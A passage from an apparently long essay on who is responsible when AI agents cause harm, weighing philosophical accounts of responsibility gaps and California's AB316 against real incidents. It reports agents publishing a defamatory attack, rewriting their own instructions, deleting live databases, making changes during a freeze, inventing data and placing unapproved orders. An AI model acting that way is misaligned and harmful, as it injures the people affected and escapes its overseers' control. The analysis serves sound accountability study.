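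The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, although one sentence reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a missing "not". Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

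That message removed a confirmation step that the agent had in effect been offering. The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The agent therefore reported to its operator by publishing, and anything harmful it wrote would reach the public at the same time as the operator, the only person who could have stopped it.

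Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own rough odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Consequence for control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | The operator had given it the means to publish and chose not to check |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The agent did what the operator wanted, and the operator wronged Shambaugh deliberately |
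| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No autonomous agent was involved |

The victim estimated the odds by judgement rather than calculation, but he gives evidence on both sides. The long articles appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, and the agent later published an apology. But nobody can verify the operator's statement, and the operator could have sent the agent messages at any time during the 59 hours.

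Under the second explanation, the operator would resemble the commander who knowingly broke the laws of war. The agent would have tracked the operator's motivating reasons but not the normative reasons against publishing falsehoods about Shambaugh. The operator would be fully responsible on either reading, which again suggests that tracking is a poor guide to blame.

### A loose personality and an anonymous operator

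The operator had given the agent the broad goal of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software, along with a file describing its personality. The file began with a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" if the agent was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

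Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary this file was. It did not tell the agent to harm anyone, and it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The rule against being an asshole gave outsiders some protection, but it was vague and conflicted with the lines about strong opinions and not standing down. If the agent acted alone, it seems to have followed those lines instead. It missed the maintainers' reason for keeping the task for humans, and it did little to serve the operator's stated aim, since insulting a maintainer is unlikely to get code accepted.

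The operator may not have written some of the lines. The file included an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed. If the agent wrote them, it was following reasons that no person had given it, which resembles Fischer and Ravizza's case of brainwashing. But the operator let the agent rewrite its own instructions and did not keep track of the result, so they can't blame the process afterwards, any more than someone who decides by coin toss can.

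The operator probably met the tracing condition. They knew that the agent could publish without review, because they had set it up that way. They also ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect their personal data. Someone who takes that precaution can understand that other people might need protection too. After the attack, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for another six days.

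The role-based reply is harder to defend in this case. The operator held no appointed position and had no profession or institution whose norms the agent could have followed. One could say that they took on the role of an open-source contributor, with its duties to maintainers, when their agent submitted code. Running an agent could also be a role in itself, like driving. Even an unlicensed driver has a duty not to hit people, so the lack of an official position would not excuse the operator. But on this view, people who run agents have the duty because the agents are theirs. We need to know whose agent it was before we can say whose duty it was, and nobody outside could tell.

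Veluwenkamp's distinction between two worries about responsibility applies here. Somebody is responsible for what happened to Shambaugh, but the public doesn't know who. Tracing requires operators to understand that others may hold them to account, but an anonymous operator can understand this and still make sure that it never happens. Tracing is also supposed to give operators a motive to prevent harm, and anonymity weakens that motive.

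The same week, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI while writing about the attack, and the article attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised under their own name, and the site published a statement. Shambaugh treats this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to criticise and the site had a reputation to protect. He therefore wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable, hold operators liable and require online platforms to enforce them. He found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt.

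The model providers could not easily have taken the operator's place, because the operator switched between models from several providers and none of them could see everything the agent was doing. At PocketOS, knowledge was divided because four companies each did part of the work, whereas here the operator had divided it and was the only one who could have put it back together.

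## Who must answer when no one had control

Shambaugh knew what had happened to him but not whom to ask about it. Most of the other victims could name several companies, but it was less clear what each company owed them, partly because "responsible" can mean blameworthy, answerable or liable.

Blaming people means holding them at fault, which is fair only if they were. People are answerable if others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that answerable people must give their reasons as well as the kind of account an eyewitness could give. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair the harm, and it can exist without fault. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, adds a separate moral duty to compensate.

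Responsibility for compensating customers, explaining what happened and accepting blame could fall on different parties after the PocketOS deletion. A rental business might have had to return a customer's deposit although it had done nothing wrong, because the customer had booked the car through that business. Crane owed the rental businesses an explanation of why their records had vanished, whether or not he was at fault. Part of the blame arguably belongs to the people at Railway who left the API without the 48-hour delay that the dashboard had.

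### The argument for a gap

The idea of a responsibility gap is older than language models. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued for it roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for a consequence only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator this control by describing how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.
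3. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while people use it.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer then has enough control, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

If people burn down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a robot dog that learns at home to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, so it must find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

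The models inside Operator and Cursor's agent did not keep training while customers used them, but nobody could predict all their actions, so the third step applies to them well enough. The fourth step is weaker. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. In another footnote, he dismisses statistics about how well such elevators perform, because statistics can't guarantee that a particular elevator won't make a mistake. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they don't know when it will lead to harm. OpenAI could not have predicted that Operator would buy Fowler's eggs, but it had measured how often the agent skipped confirmations and could use that measurement to decide what to release and what to promise.

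### Whether gaps arise, and whether they matter

According to Königs, a responsibility gap exists when it would be unfair to blame anyone for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. In his example, an engineer sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is responsible because she was careless, however autonomous the vehicle was. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs objects that people who believe in such gaps have not specified what that situation would look like.

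He notes one dissenter, John Danaher, who holds that negligence alone doesn't justify retribution. But if negligent people are never to blame, that is true whether or not they use machines, so the machine's autonomy wouldn't have created the gap.

None of the main incidents clearly meets Königs's conditions. Replit let its agent change live data, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after agents had already reached the internet. The best candidate for a gap is the case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files, because the developer had given a sensible instruction. But Anthropic knew that agents make this kind of mistake, so it would still have to show that it took reasonable precautions.

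*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in an academic handbook, describes two problems that are easy to mistake for a responsibility gap. In the first, someone is to blame but is hard to identify. People who step in chewing gum, for example, usually can't find out who dropped it. In the second, many people are responsible, and it is hard to decide who is responsible for what. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. The attack on Shambaugh resembles the first problem, and the PocketOS deletion resembles the second.

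The chapter also argues that today's machines can't themselves be responsible, because holding something responsible makes no sense if other people's reactions can't affect it. On this view, Replit's agent did not answer for the deletion when it wrote an apology, and the people behind it still owed Lemkin an explanation.

Königs also argues that a gap would not be very worrying if it did arise. People may not act much more dangerously when nobody can fairly blame them for the results, since a company that has to pay for damage still has a reason to prevent it. But victims don't learn from a payment why the harm happened, and a large company may find it cheaper to pay than to take precautions.

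Other philosophers want to replace the concept of a responsibility gap. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp calls the concept defective and proposes two others in its place, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Baum and colleagues prefer the term "control gap", which people close by making a system's risks acceptable rather than by finding someone to blame. The idea of a control gap fits Yue's case well. Several people may share responsibility for the deletion of her email, but at the time she needed a stop command that worked from her phone.

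### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident with a complex automated system, people sometimes blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed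 the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and cut corners on testing the valves.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

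Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are more likely to form soon after a well-publicised accident, when people know who was at the controls but little else.

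Amazon came close to creating a crumple zone when it responded to the report about its coding agent, Kiro. By calling the outage "user error", it shifted blame from the tool to the engineer. Lemkin and Crane are less clear cases. Critics treated both harshly, but Lemkin carried on after days of warnings, and Crane's company had left a powerful token in a readable file. It is fair to blame people for the part they controlled, but only for that part.

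With AI agents, blame often moves in the opposite direction, toward the software. Headlines about "rogue" agents and their written confessions suggest that the software is at fault, which suits the people and companies behind it. Elish cites a 1996 article by Helen Nissenbaum that lists blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. Railway's chief executive blamed both the agent and the customer when he spoke of a "rogue customer AI".

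### Owing an account without fault

Kiener rejects the idea of a gap for a different reason. He argues that people can be answerable for a harm even if they did nothing wrong, provided that they caused it or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this "strict moral answerability". His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The argument goes like this:

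1. People who do something risky, such as driving, have an obligation to guard against the harm it can cause.
2. If we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason doesn't disappear, but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener takes this step from the legal philosopher John Gardner.
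3. The driver took every reasonable precaution, but the purpose of the precautions was to keep pedestrians safe, and a child is dead. The reason behind them therefore still applies to him.
4. If he dismisses the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, he shows disrespect for the child's family and harms them further.
5. He can avoid this by telling them what happened and what care he took, so doing so is at least part of the next best thing.
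6. He therefore owes them an account, although he was not at fault.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we judge such cases, not as a proof. The driver may only need to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and if this is true, he escapes blame. Strict legal liability is harsher, because a defendant can't escape it by proving that they took care.

The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a driver who did everything right has no judgement to reconsider. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, discuss Shoemaker's further objection that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. The driver had no such opportunity because he could not have foreseen the accident.

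Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to respond in the moment, but he had an earlier chance to take precautions. Checking the brakes, for example, is already a response to the reasons against hitting someone. So even if a particular accident was unforeseeable, anyone obliged to guard against accidents had the kind of opportunity answerability requires.

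This answers the objection about opportunity. But Shoemaker could accept that the driver had the earlier opportunity and reply that he used it perfectly, so he owes the family sympathy and not an answer. The argument about disrespect has to address this reply. It seems right that the family is entitled to hear from the driver himself, and that a kind stranger could not take his place. Whether we call this "responsibility" matters less, since he owes them the conversation either way.

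The distinction between the two opportunities suits AI agents. Crane could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds, and nobody at OpenAI was watching Fowler's checkout page. People who delegate to an agent give up most of their chances to step in, but they can still take precautions beforehand, such as writing down the agent's limits. If harm occurs anyway, Baum and colleagues hold the supervisor answerable for it, as long as the supervisor's role obliged them to guard against that type of harm.

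The right to demand an answer belongs to the people whose interests the supervisor was supposed to protect. They keep this right even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The supervisor can still defend the decision to use the agent, or admit a fault but offer an excuse, such as ignorance they could not have been expected to overcome. They can also reply that the harm lay outside their role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these replies is true, they can apologise. Amazon mostly denied that its agent was the cause. OpenAI admitted fault for the attack on Hugging Face but also offered its lack of intent as something like an excuse.

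### Four ways to fail

An explanation should identify what went wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, according to what happened to the supervisor's instructions:

- Specification: the instructions were incomplete or unsuitable. The supervisor answers for this.
- Translation: the system could not put the instructions into a form the agent could take up. The provider of the system answers.
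- Compliance: the agent did not act on the instructions, and no other part of the system made it do so. The provider answers here too.
- Inspection: nobody properly checked what the agent had done. The supervisor answers, unless the system made checking impossible, in which case the provider does.

The imaginary secretary agent that declined meetings with students is an example of a specification failure, because the head of the research group never wrote down that mentoring mattered. If Yue is right that her instruction to wait disappeared when the software summarised the conversation, hers was a translation failure. The cases of Replit, Operator and PocketOS all seem to be mainly compliance failures:

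| Case | Main failure | Contributing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Compliance: the agent made changes during a freeze | Translation: Lemkin had no way to turn the freeze into a block on changes |
| Operator | Compliance: the agent placed an order without asking | None clear |
| PocketOS | Compliance: the agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to touch | Specification: PocketOS left a powerful token in a readable file. Translation: Railway offered no token for web domains alone |

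Replit's case was probably not a specification failure, because the agent acknowledged in its own messages that it needed approval, though the exact wording of the freeze is unknown. Inspection was not the main problem either, because Lemkin caught the agent inventing data and kept using the agent anyway. None of the four types quite fits someone who finds a problem and continues, although Baum and colleagues do blame people for careless revision.

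OpenAI's confirmation rule covered vague requests, so this wasn't a specification failure, even though Fowler never told Operator not to buy anything. Inspection didn't fail either, because OpenAI had measured the problem. As in Lemkin's case, the criticism is about what OpenAI did next.

The PocketOS case is the hardest to place. The purpose of the rule against destructive commands plainly covered the database, but the rule mentioned only git, so a critic could call the instructions incomplete. Railway's tokens fit the pattern of a translation failure because Railway's system had no way to enforce the limit Crane wanted, though the term is a slight stretch because he was limiting a token rather than instructing an agent.

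All three cases fall under compliance, so the label isn't very informative. It would probably also cover Claude Opus 5's deletion of a live database, although that agent seems to have had a fact wrong, which would call for a different remedy. The scheme also focuses on instructions and has no obvious place for missing backups, which made several of these losses much worse.

### More than one supervisor

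Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it would need further work to cover supervision by several people or by an institution, or agents that negotiate with one another. The account covers Yue's case and that of the anonymous operator whose agent attacked Shambaugh, but not most of the other incidents. For example, Fowler and OpenAI both set rules for Operator. In the attack on Hugging Face, the supervisor was a company, and about 700 agents took part.

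The limit matters because "the provider answers" can refer to several companies. The provider is OpenAI in the Operator case, but could be Anthropic, Cursor or Railway in the PocketOS case. The classification doesn't determine which of them Crane should have asked, or how much each had to explain.

Kiener's account covers cases with many contributors because it applies to each of them separately. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds up a self-driving car when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people contribute. He excludes people whose mistakes played no part, such as the designer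 of a faulty backup system that never had to run.

The PocketOS deletion was similar. Crane would probably have kept his data if his company had stored the token elsewhere, if Railway's API had delayed the deletion, or if the agent had asked first. On Kiener's view, the people behind the token storage, the API and the agent each owe an answer for the whole loss, and none can refuse by pointing to the others.

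This creates another problem, which Kiener calls responsibility "abundance". There may be too many answerable people to question them all, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. It also helps when someone volunteers to answer, because others can then fairly hold that person answerable. Replit's chief executive volunteered within days, but Cursor and Anthropic apparently did not after the PocketOS deletion.

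It would be practical for each party to start by asking the company it had chosen to deal with. A customer without a car could ask the rental business, which could ask Crane, who could ask Railway and Cursor. Each could pass on facts that the others lacked. This doesn't work for outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no dealings with the agents' supervisor in that role. They should be able to start with whoever ran the agent.

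Kiener also suggests that a fair system of answering might leave little need for blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. But an explanation can take little effort to give. Crane's customers needed their bookings back, and sincere explanations from all four companies would not have restored them.

### Liability without understanding

A court can order a company to pay without finding that any of its employees met the tracing condition. Under strict liability, it can do so even if the company took every precaution. Ordering compensation doesn't judge anyone's character, so it is less unfair than it may seem. Somebody has to bear the loss, and it may be fairer to place it on a company that profits from an agent than on a victim who never used it.

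Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together and warns that the gap threatens the foundation of liability in law. But he observes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Lawmakers could decide who pays for what an agent did even if nobody were to blame for it.

California has restricted the use of the gap argument in court. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The bill that added this section became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was thinking of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the law covers AI in general.

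The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A victim who relies on that rule must still prove that the defendant did not take ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence about whether they caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it.

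A company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, which could revive part of Matthias's argument. That defense would depend largely on how specific the prediction has to be. Nobody could have foreseen a $31.43 order for eggs, but OpenAI had published the rate at which Operator failed to ask for confirmation. Courts would also have to consider what a careful company would have discovered, or they would reward companies that avoid testing their agents.

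Defendants may also argue that other people were partly at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Courts that apply comparative fault divide the damages among the parties, although Kiener refuses to divide responsibility this way. Dividing the damages is sensible because the victim should not collect the full loss four times, even if four companies can each owe a full explanation.

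The law's wording may not cover infrastructure companies. In a case like PocketOS, it would apply to Anthropic as the model's developer, to Cursor, and to PocketOS as the user. Railway had not developed, modified or used the agent, so the law might not stop it from blaming the agent. Railway would still have to defend its API's design under ordinary negligence rules, unless its contract with the customer limited such claims.

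Contracts will probably settle many disputes between businesses. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that these contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. Courts may also be sceptical if a company disclaims responsibility for an agent that it designed or controlled in practice. In a case against Workday, which sells human resources software, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that the company's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Workday could therefore face liability directly, along with the employers.

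In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had asked it to log in, but Amazon had not authorised the access. The ruling concerns what an agent may access, not damage it has caused. By June, the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, websites will be able to shut out agents that their customers want to use. It would do less to help customers whose agents exceed their instructions on a site that allows them, as when Operator bought Fowler's eggs on Instacart, which was one of OpenAI's partners at the time.
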